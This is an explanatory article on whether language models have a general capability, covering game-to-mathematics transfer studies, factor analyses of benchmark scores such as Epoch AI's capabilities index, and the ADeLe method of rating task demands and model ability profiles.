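The results have at least three possible explanations, and more than one may be right.

Games and mathematics may share steps of reasoning. In Kuhn poker, a player can work out what happens after folding and after calling, then compare the two. Someone solving an equation can likewise try *n* = 0, *n* = 1 and so on. In *SPIRAL*, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for such habits in the models' written reasoning. Late in training, this case-by-case approach appeared in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. Calculating expected values appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, perhaps because fewer mathematics problems call for it. These figures don't show that the model learned the habits from the games or that the habits produced the right answers.

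A model's written reasoning may also have little to do with its choice of move. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, trained a model to predict the best chess move directly and then used reinforcement learning. It played better than models trained in other ways, but its reasoning often didn't fit the move it chose. A model trained on sequences of several moves played about as well and had more consistent reasoning.

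The models may have learned to write longer answers, which gives them more room to work through a problem and check the solution. This seems likely for the logic puzzles in *ChessArena*, which tested Qwen3-8B with its long-reasoning mode off. After chess training, the model worked in more steps and often checked its solution at the end. Its success rate on medium-sized puzzles rose from 12.1% to 55.4%. Turning on long reasoning in the original model might have had a similar effect. Length is a less likely explanation for *SPIRAL*, where responses during training stayed at roughly 1,300 to 1,500 characters while scores on the outside tests rose.

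Finally, a model may learn to give its answer in the required format. *SPIRAL* reports evidence of this from Pig Dice, a game in which players roll a die repeatedly and decide when to stop. The untrained base model won 0.2% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash. After training on any one of the three games, including noughts and crosses, it won at least 97.6%. But a version that had ordinary training in following instructions and none of this game training also won 97.6%. Noughts and crosses can't have taught the model much about dice, so the model probably learned how to take part in a game at all.

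The *lmgame-Bench* results could have a similar cause, since the tests used the same style of prompt as the game training. Format is a weaker explanation for the Snake results. When Xie and colleagues rewarded random moves instead of correct ones, the model still had to answer in the same format, but its average on the outside tests rose only from 49.1% to 49.4%, compared with 62.3% when they rewarded correct moves. Training the model to copy the correct moves, without reinforcement learning, lowered the average to 47.2%.

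Random rewards work somewhat like an active control group, because the model gets the same practice without useful feedback about the game. The mathematics training in *ChessArena*, another control, shows that reinforcement learning alone didn't produce the gain on logic puzzles. But a model that learned from the chess material and then trained on mathematics reached 42.4% on those puzzles, most of the way to the 48.0% reached with chess in both stages. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the style of reasoning in the first stage, rather than from learning to choose better moves.

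Reasoning more thoroughly doesn't always improve a model's performance. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave two models 1,000 examples of chess reasoning written by OpenAI's o3. The models' explanations became much more thorough, but after reinforcement learning neither model solved more puzzles than before, and one solved fewer. The original models couldn't reliably work out the position after a few moves. Hwang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a model already knows. If so, training on a game could raise a model's mathematics score by getting it to use mathematics it had already learned.

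## Why do scores on different AI benchmarks rise together?

Training a model on one game improves its scores on some tests and not on others. But when researchers compare many finished models, those that do well on one benchmark usually do well on most others, across subjects such as biology, programming and contest mathematics. A single general capability would explain this, but so would newer models being better at everything.

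### From a table of scores to one number

Suppose five language models take four tests, each marked out of 100. These scores are invented:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Chess | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| D | 70 | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| E | 90 | 90 | 70 | 90 |

The models rank in much the same order on every test. Mathematics scores have a correlation of 0.9 with scores on each of the other three tests, and the average correlation across all six pairs of tests is 0.83.

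Principal component analysis summarises such a table. The researcher first rescales the four tests to have the same spread, then computes the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component. Here it gives the tests almost equal weight and accounts for 88% of the total variance (a measure of spread), so one number per model reproduces most of the table. The second component is the weighted sum that accounts for the most remaining variance.

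If the four tests were uncorrelated, the first component would still explain 25% of the variance. When every pair of *p* tests has the same correlation *r*, its share is (1 + (p − 1) × r) / p. A correlation of 0.5 gives 63% with four tests but only 51% with 39, so studies with few benchmarks tend to report higher shares.

Factor analysis, a related method, assumes that each score has a part shared across tests and a part specific to one test, such as the effect of an unusual answer format. A factor is a supposed common source of the shared part, and a test's loading is how closely its scores follow the factor. Some researchers report the percentage of all the variance that a factor explains, while others report the percentage of only the shared variance, so their figures aren't strictly comparable.

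Researchers often decide how many components or factors to keep by running the same calculation on random tables of the same size. They keep only the components or factors larger than random data would produce.

### The same pattern in real scores

Epoch AI has built a public index on this pattern. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

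expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is the S-shaped curve from item response theory. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 130 should score 27% and a model at 150 should score 73%. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. As with Elo ratings, only the differences between models are meaningful. Two models can be compared without results on the same tests, provided other models' results connect those tests. Each model needs at least four scores.

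The index fits well, which it would not do if the benchmarks were unrelated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first principal component of the underlying scores explains about half the variance, and that every benchmark has a positive weight in it. Many models had missing scores, which Epoch AI filled in from the results of similar models.

The second component was barely larger than would be expected from random data. It had positive weights on tests that involve carrying out tasks on a computer, and negative weights on tests of vision and extremely hard mathematics. A colleague recognised the pattern as "Claude". The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models.

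Other researchers have found an even stronger first dimension:

- Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes a leaderboard. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on their single factor.
- Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used the same leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The models are "configurations", so one model at two reasoning settings counts twice.
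- Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Across eight benchmarks, all 28 pairs had positive correlations, from 0.42 to 0.96, with an average of 0.82. Only 19 models had scores on all five benchmarks in the main analysis.
- Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used openly available models and 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of short puzzles that range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects.

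| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variance |

Krakauer notes that the first component of people's scores on mental tests typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance. Language models' scores on different tests therefore seem to rise together more than people's do, but these samples range from weak early models to the best of their time. A sample of people aged four to forty would also show very high correlations between tests.

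### Newer and larger models

Suppose every AI company has one team working on mathematics and another on programming, and neither team's work helps the other. If scores in both subjects rise by 20 points a year, a table covering three years of models will still show a strong correlation between them.

Release dates account for about half the variation in the leading factor in Zhu's data. When Zhu subtracted the part of each score that the release date predicts and repeated the analysis, the factor's share of the shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the margin of error runs from a small rise to a fall of 33 points. When Krakauer removed a straight-line trend over time from the 19 models' scores, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%.

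Kearns looked at model size, measured by the number of parameters. His average correlation between tests was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he subtracted the part of each score that size predicts. The dominant factor in his ordinary analysis also followed size fairly closely. He concludes that this factor mostly stands in for size, which would be a failure of construct validity, because people who interpret the factor as a capability would be mistaking a design choice for one.

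In his alternative, the structured capabilities model, size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. Three factors then replace the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first is strongest on simple counting and reading from lists, the second on tasks such as recognising sarcasm, and the third on puzzles that require keeping track of many steps.

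This separation is less clear evidence against a general factor than it seems. Kearns also rescaled the scores to stretch differences near the bottom and top of each test, and the rescaling alone, without any information about size, produced almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%). His new model predicted scores on tests he had left out with a lower average error than a method based on principal components, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

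Controlling for model size can also hide some of the general ability the researcher wants to measure, because making a network larger may improve its reasoning in general. An average correlation of 0.48 is still substantial.

### What fell in "The Rise and Fall of G"

Krakauer's "G" is the first principal component, named after *g*, psychologists' symbol for general intelligence. The "fall" in the title refers to G's share of the variance, which shrank even as models' scores on G kept rising. On five benchmarks, G accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. On a shorter list of four benchmarks, its share dropped to 64% among models released after that, but there were only four such models.

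Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation. In the first period, companies were training larger versions of much the same design, so every skill improved together. Later they began to take different approaches, such as training some models to reason at length before answering.

That may be right, but seven models per period is very few, and the periods also differ in two other ways. The first period is about twice as long, so it includes more of the general improvement over time that makes scores rise together. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, which leaves less room for models to differ. In the invented table, mathematics and chess have a correlation of 0.9 across all five models but only 0.5 across the top three, although none of the models has specialised. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time in order of release, keeping the earlier ones, G's share on four benchmarks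 never fell below 90%.

Krakauer also found that, after subtracting G, scores still rose together within two pairs of tests: contest mathematics with graduate-level science questions, and school arithmetic with short programming exercises. Correlations between tests in different pairs were mostly negative, as low as −0.80. Krakauer interprets these as trade-offs, in which improving one kind of skill weakens another.

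Arithmetic alone would produce many of those negative values. Once the first component is removed, the weighted remainders of a model's five scores must add up to zero, so a model that scores above expectation on one test must score below it on others. With five tests of roughly equal weight, the average correlation must be near −0.25, and Krakauer's is −0.24. The grouping into pairs could still be real, but it is based on a tenth of the variance, and the second component was no larger than random data would give. Among the later seven models, the link between contest mathematics and science questions had almost disappeared.

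Small samples can also hide real factors. The comparison with random data supported one factor for Zhu's 96 configurations and five for Kearns's 4,395 models. The two studies also used different tests, but a weak second factor is much easier to detect among thousands of models than among 19 or 96.

### One ability or many?

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant dimension. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes separate work. Customers want models that can do everything, so developers do all of that work at once and the scores rise together.

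Both worlds would produce roughly the same table of benchmark scores. Controlling for release date wouldn't show which world we are in, because a company with more money could outperform its rivals on every test in either one.

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed general intelligence to explain why people's scores on different tests rise together. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that each test might draw on many small processes, and that scores would rise together if the tests shared some of them. Thomson's explanation fits AI benchmarks well. Nearly all of them require a model to read a question in English, follow instructions and give an answer in the right form, so a model that improves at those subskills will score higher on all of them, even without one general ability to reason.

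Epoch AI considers the Claude component slight evidence for the contingent world, in which scores rise together without a single underlying ability. Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer tasks, but this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one ability governed everything. But they might be buying it because it improves other skills too.

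A better test would use a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no developer has prepared for. If scores on it followed the general dimension, that would favour the deep world. But Epoch AI says outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what is in its training data. It also says that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract attention, so the well-known unusual ones are not a fair sample.

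The test also works only if models differ in the ability being tested. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes EBR-bench, in which a model plays the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly to see whether it learns from experience. As of July 2026, there was little sign that any model did. If no model learns, there are no differences in learning to correlate with the index.

Training experiments give more direct evidence about the cause, because a researcher can improve one skill and see whether the others improve too. In the deep world they should all improve, but in the experiments with games only some did. GPT-6 Astra, which is superb at mathematics but plays chess at an amateur level, also fits the contingent world better. Both results count against a broad ability that determines performance on every task, though neither rules out one that helps with many.

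### Adding a chess engine and a driving system

We can add two specialised systems to the invented table. A chess engine scores 100 at chess and 0 on the other three tests. A driving system scores 100 at driving and 0 on the rest. The language models' scores stay the same.

| | Five language models | With both specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of mathematics and programming | 0.90 | 0.95 |
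| Correlation of mathematics and chess | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Correlation of mathematics and driving | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Correlation of chess and driving | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Share of the first component | 88% | 59% |

Before the two specialist systems were added, chess and driving looked like two measures of the same thing. Now systems that score higher on one tend to score slightly lower on the other. Mathematics and programming scores have become more strongly correlated, but only because both new systems score zero on both. Adding a few more specialists in other fields would weaken most of the remaining correlations too.

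A general factor therefore describes the set of systems tested as well as the set of tests. The 88% correctly described five programs of the same type, built from similar data for similar customers, but it gave no evidence about whether playing chess and driving a car require the same ability.

Real indexes avoid this problem by leaving such systems out. Stockfish couldn't attempt even four of Epoch AI's benchmarks, so it wouldn't get an ECI score. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field.

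Adding people's real scores to the table has a similar effect. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, places groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, on the same scale as the models. Most people find abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single number can't rank people above a model on the puzzles and below it on the science. On one set of science questions, skilled people from outside the field got 22% right, slightly below chance, and the best model got 95%.

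The lab replaced the single number with four, which predicted left-out scores much better but were harder to estimate. Only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs found different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill.

### What one index can predict

Zhu tested how well a single number predicts benchmark scores by hiding one benchmark at a time and estimating its scores from the other eleven. On four benchmarks modelled on paid work, a model's average score on the other eleven explained 77% of the variance, with a typical error of about half a standard deviation. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%, but with some prediction methods the extra factors made the results worse. The estimates for each work-like benchmark drew on the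 other three, so predicting scores on a new kind of job would be harder.

An index is therefore a good way to rank general-purpose language models that clearly differ in overall capability, and to estimate a missing score on an ordinary benchmark. It helps less with the choice most buyers face, between models released at about the same time. Zhu points out that ranking models released months apart largely means ranking them on a dimension that tracks release date. Differences on particular tests matter more when models are released close together, and Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 on the mathematics index and 155 overall does as well at mathematics as one would expect of a model with a higher overall score.

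The size of a gap is harder to interpret than its direction. Epoch AI thinks a ten-point difference should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis objects in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that the statistical model's assumptions determine the spacing, as they do for IQ, where the steps from 85 to 100 and from 115 to 130 need not represent equal increases in intelligence.

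The index is least reliable for unusual tasks. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a picture version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which the solver works out which shape completes a three-by-three grid. Scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks. With only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, but the average could not replace giving the test. Scores correlated more strongly, at 0.87, with those on ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract grid puzzles, among the six models that had taken both tests.

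## Can tasks be compared by the abilities they demand?

A single index can't explain why a model does well on most benchmarks but badly on Raven's puzzles. For that, researchers need to know which abilities the puzzles demand and how much of each the model has. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026) measures both on the same scales, using a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels").

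A demand level is a rating of how much of a given ability a test question requires. An ability profile lists a system's estimated level on each of those abilities. Researchers who rate both a chess puzzle and a driving decision for spatial reasoning can compare how much each requires without converting Elo ratings into crash rates.

### From test questions to an ability profile

ADeLe starts with 18 rubrics, which are scoring guides with examples for each level from 0 (not required) to 5+ (very high). Eleven cover broad abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and working out what other people think. Five cover kinds of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. For logical reasoning, naming the capital of Austria is level 0, working out which day follows Monday is level 1, and finding an order for recording seven albums that follows given rules is level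 4.

Zhou and colleagues then built the profiles in five steps:

1. They collected 16,108 questions, covering 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks.
2. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each question on all 18 rubrics, which produced 289,944 ratings.
3. They gave the questions to 15 language models.
4. For each model and each ability, they calculated the share of correct answers at each demand level and fitted an S-shaped curve.
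5. They took the demand level at which the curve passes 50% as the model's ability.

Few questions require only one ability. If a question needs level 2 arithmetic and level 5 chemistry, a wrong answer is weak evidence about the model's arithmetic. The researchers therefore used a question to measure an ability only if none of its other demands was higher. For Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of natural science, that left 3,785 questions and gave an ability of 4.3, the level at which the model has an even chance of answering correctly. Its chance falls as demand rises, along a curve of the same form as in Epoch AI's index, with ability in place of capability and demand in place of difficulty. With a slope of 1, chosen here for illustration, the model would answer about 79% of level 3 questions correctly and 33% of those at level 5.

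Llama answered 62% of the 3,785 questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the 699 hardest ones 500 times would lower this score below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3, because the share of correct answers at each level would be the same. Unlike a general factor, the ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test. That dependence is why adding a chess engine and a driving system changed the general factor so much.

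But an ability estimate still depends somewhat on the choice of questions. A level 4 science question that also needs level 4 logic counts toward the science curve. Adding many such questions would lower the science score of a model that reasons badly, even if it knew just as much science.

The profiles show that models improve unevenly. A model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, while training it to reason at length improved its logic and mathematics. This training also seemed to improve its reasoning about other people's beliefs, though only about 300 questions tested that.

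The ratings also show what existing benchmarks test. For example, a Chinese civil service examination described as a test of logical reasoning also requires high levels of several other abilities. After *Nature* published the method, the ADeLe Team wrote a defence of it that checked 14 benchmarks against their designers' claims. By the team's criteria, nine of them did not properly measure any ability their designers claimed.

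### Why a system should fail a particular question

In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on them.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Question's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |

The system should fail because its second ability is two levels too low. Comparing averages would wrongly predict success, since the system's average ability is 2.25 and the question's average demand is only 1.25. Based on the profiles, the system might succeed if a developer raised its second ability above 4, or if someone rewrote the question to demand only level 1 of that ability.

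This example uses a conjunctive rule. For their predictions, Zhou and colleagues instead had a program learn from the data how demand levels relate to success.

### Predictions on unseen tasks

The program is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It takes a question's 18 demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, and estimates the chance that a particular model will answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues compared it with a small language model that they trained on the full text of the questions, and with a second random forest that used a numerical summary of the words.

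They scored all three by AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing at random would score 0.5, and so would predicting the model's average score for every question. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Source of the new questions | Demand levels | Trained language model | Word summary |
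|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the predictor had seen | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Unseen tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Unseen benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, predictions based on the demand levels were no better than the trained language model's, but they needed much less computation. Training the language model took 300 hours on a graphics chip for each system, while training the random forest that used the demand levels took four seconds on a laptop processor. The demand levels had a clearer advantage on unseen benchmarks, where their predicted probabilities were wrong by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for the other two predictors.

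These averages are from the 2025 preprint. The ADeLe Team's later figures for individual models differ from the preprint's by no more than 0.006. On unseen tasks, the later figures are 0.851 for GPT-4o, 0.843 for Llama-3.1-405B and 0.809 for OpenAI's o1. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That number seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882 on tasks the predictor had already seen, and AUROC is not the percentage of predictions that are correct.

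The method worked less well for o1, the strongest model in the study, than for GPT-4o, with AUROCs of 0.710 and 0.826 on unseen benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute such results partly to a shortage of very hard questions, since the best models often succeeded even at level 5. Today's models are far stronger than any of the 15 in the study, so this shortage is now a bigger problem. An ability score above 5 depends heavily on the curve's built-in assumption that success falls to zero at level 20.

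Good predictions also don't show that language models have 18 separate abilities. Zhou and colleagues got comparable results with only six of the ratings, and the ADeLe Team says the initial choice of abilities matters little if researchers then test which ones predict success.

### Familiar, bundled and guessable questions

Three features of a question can change a model's score without changing the ability it is supposed to test.

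A model may have seen a question before, so ADeLe rates how unusual each question is, from 0 for "What is 2 + 2?" to 5+ for designing Formula 1 circuits in the shapes of constellations. A well-known chess opening would rate low and a board with randomly placed pieces much higher, so this rating could help explain why models play much worse on random boards.

Test designers can also make a test harder by bundling easy questions together. If a model gets 97% of simple additions right and its errors are independent, it will get ten in a row right only 74% of the time, although each addition is as easy as before. ADeLe accounts for this with a rating called volume, based on how long a competent person would need. Each level above the first covers times about ten times as long as the level below, so level 2 is one to ten minutes and level 3 is ten to 100 minutes. The ADeLe Team notes that volume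 is similar to METR's time horizons. The team found that volume was a strong predictor of success, but adding other abilities improved the predictions substantially.

Finally, a model may guess the answer. ADeLe records the chance that a random guess will be wrong, which is 75% with four options.

Rating these effects makes them visible but doesn't fully separate them from ability. GPT-4o estimated how unusual a question was from the question itself, without searching any model's training data. Hard questions also tend to be unusual and long, so it is difficult to tell which of these features caused a failure.

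### A chess puzzle and a driving decision

The rubrics can be applied to chess and driving. Suppose a model gets a written chess position with about 25 pieces and has to find the only winning move, a sacrifice whose benefit appears three moves later. In the driving question, the model is in the position of the Waymo taxi that lost sight of the police officer who had stopped it, and has to decide whether the car should go.

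The levels below are illustrations based on the rubrics' examples, not ratings from Zhou and colleagues.

| Ability | Chess puzzle | Driving decision |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and scanning | 3 | 4 |
| Logical reasoning | 4 | 2 |
| Spatial and physical reasoning | 3 | 4 |
| Understanding other minds | 0 | 3 |
| Recognising what one doesn't know | 3 | 3 |
| Professional knowledge | 0 | 1 |

The chess puzzle requires a long chain of "if I go here, they go there" reasoning, but the solver can calculate the opponent's best reply without wondering what the opponent is thinking. The driving decision takes little logic, but it requires tracking several moving things and realising that the officer probably still wants the car to wait.

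A system with an attention level of 3.5 and at least 5 on every other ability would probably solve the puzzle and fail the driving question. Its profile would show that attention was the reason, which a chess rating and a crash rate couldn't show.

The sketch also shows where the rubrics fit badly. They have no obvious place for knowledge of chess openings, and they list traffic signs twice, as level 1 professional knowledge and level 2 everyday knowledge. Stockfish would find the winning move immediately, but it can't have an ability profile because it can't read the other questions. The score of 4 for logical reasoning also doesn't apply to Stockfish's search, because it describes what the puzzle demands of a solver that reasons its way to the answer.

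Zhou and colleagues took their list of abilities from research on people, animals and AI, but left out some human abilities, such as working memory, because they thought these revealed little about machines. Other researchers disagree. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method but includes working memory.

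### Equal numbers, unequal demands

Comparing levels across a row of the table is safer than comparing them down a column. Two questions rated level 4 for spatial reasoning were at least rated with the same guide, whereas level 4 for logic comes from a different guide.

Zhou and colleagues wanted levels to be comparable across abilities too. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten should be able to answer a level 2 question, one in 1,000 a level 4 question and one in 10,000 a level 5 question. They based this rule on how many people reach each stage of education, then extended it to the other abilities.

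Some of the scales' own examples don't fit their levels. One level 4 example for understanding other minds is knowing that Sally will look for her marble in the basket where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it. Most five-year-olds can work this out. Following the plot of a romance novel is level 5+ on the same scale, though far more than one person in 10,000 can do it. Knowing the principles of homological algebra is also level 5+, on the scale for mathematical knowledge. A system that reaches level 5 on both scales therefore hasn't shown two equally rare abilities.

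Prunty and colleagues use level 4 to mean a high demand on any ability, but they don't assume that the same level on two abilities represents an equal demand.

The ratings are another source of error, because a language model, GPT-4o, produces them. To check them, five of ADeLe's authors rated samples of 50 questions for each rubric and discussed their larger disagreements. Agreement between their final ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. That is reassuring, although people who helped develop the rubrics may understand them better than outsiders would.

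Prunty and colleagues compared two language models from different companies, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, as raters. For 16 of the 18 abilities, the correlation between the two sets of ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. For the other two it was no higher than 0.09, so the researchers dropped those abilities. Drivers need both of them: prospective memory, which means remembering to do something later, and a combination of attention with resisting distractions and impulses. The study shows how badly two capable raters can disagree, but it used different rubrics from ADeLe's, so it doesn't show that ADeLe's attention ratings are unreliable.

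### What written questions leave out

ADeLe's first version contains only text. The ADeLe paper says that this version doesn't fully cover navigation and excludes vision and robotics, and it invites others to add these. Until someone does, ADeLe can profile a model's ability to answer questions about driving but not a self-driving car's ability to drive.

A real car would have to detect the officer, keep track of the instruction after the officer is out of view, and decide in time while controlling its speed. The written question gives the officer and the instruction in one sentence, so a model doesn't have to do the first two. The tests also had no time limit, and the reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens before answering.

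The profile also has no level for combining abilities. Everitt and colleagues found that models measured blocks less carefully when measuring was only one part of a larger task. A system could therefore meet every demand separately and still fail when it had to meet them together. Prunty and colleagues give the related example that a person with excellent spatial reasoning still can't drive well without having learned the physical routines.

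New rubrics for vision and reaction time would help, but the test items would also have to change. To learn whether a car can do several things at once, researchers would need to watch it drive, on a road or in a simulator, and rate the demands of each situation as it unfolded.

### Expert ratings and percentages

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI Capability Indicators, which cover nine domains, in June 2025. The ADeLe Team, which has a competing method, explains that experts assign levels to AI systems instead of calculating them from test results. The team accepts that this is simpler and can be useful to policymakers. Experts can also consider machines that can't take a written test. But they might credit a machine with human abilities because of what it achieves, as early researchers did with chess.

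*A Definition of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), which Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, takes its categories from the leading theory of human abilities and combines a system's scores into an overall percentage. The GPT-5 profile that Fourati averaged in different ways comes from this paper. For someone who needs a system to remember last week's instructions, GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories is more useful than its total. The ADeLe Team mainly objects that a percentage in each category isn't a demand level, so nobody can match it against a new task.

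### Matching AI systems to jobs

Prunty and colleagues tried that kind of matching for office and manual work. They used 19,535 test questions to estimate ability profiles for six AI systems from Google and OpenAI. They merged the 16 abilities they had kept into eight because many tended to occur in the same questions.

The researchers didn't have test questions for people's jobs, so they surveyed employees. After quality checks, they had answers from 410 people in six areas of work. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job, and for each activity divided 100 points among the five abilities they thought mattered most. The researchers used these points as weights to average a system's abilities into a suitability score. The weights describe how important an ability is, not how much of it the job requires, so a high score doesn't mean a system can do the work.

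To check the method, the researchers simulated 20 AI systems with known abilities and tried to recover those abilities from the simulated answers. The estimates had a correlation of 0.92 with the true pattern of strengths and weaknesses, and 0.98 with the true overall level. The suitability scores put two systems in the right order about 90% of the time. But the researchers used the same equations to create and analyse the answers so, as they acknowledge, the check shows that the method works if the equations are right, not that the equations describe real tasks.

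All six real systems had similar profiles. They scored highest on factual knowledge, at 5.6 on average, and lowest on object permanence, at 0.3. Object permanence means understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight, and the driving question about the hidden officer depends on it. However, Prunty and colleagues don't assume that levels are equal across abilities, so the gap between the two scores may partly reflect where each scale starts.

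The starting points also matter for the suitability scores. Suppose planning a delivery route depends 75% on planning and 25% on social understanding, while calming an angry customer depends 25% on planning and 75% on social understanding. System A has levels of 4 for planning and 2 for social understanding, and system B has 3 for both. Now suppose someone adds three to every level on the social scale. The scores below are averages of the levels, as in the study, which averages levels on a logarithmic scale.

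| | Route | Customer | Route, new scale | Customer, new scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 3.50 | 2.50 | 4.25 | 4.75 |
| System B | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 5.25 |

On both scales, A is better than B for the route and B is better for the customer, each by 0.5. But A seems better suited to routes than to customers on the old scale, and better suited to customers on the new one, although A itself has not changed. It is therefore safer for a company to use such scores to choose a system for a job than to decide which of two jobs a system does better. Even the choice of system could change if a step between levels meant more on one scale than on the other.
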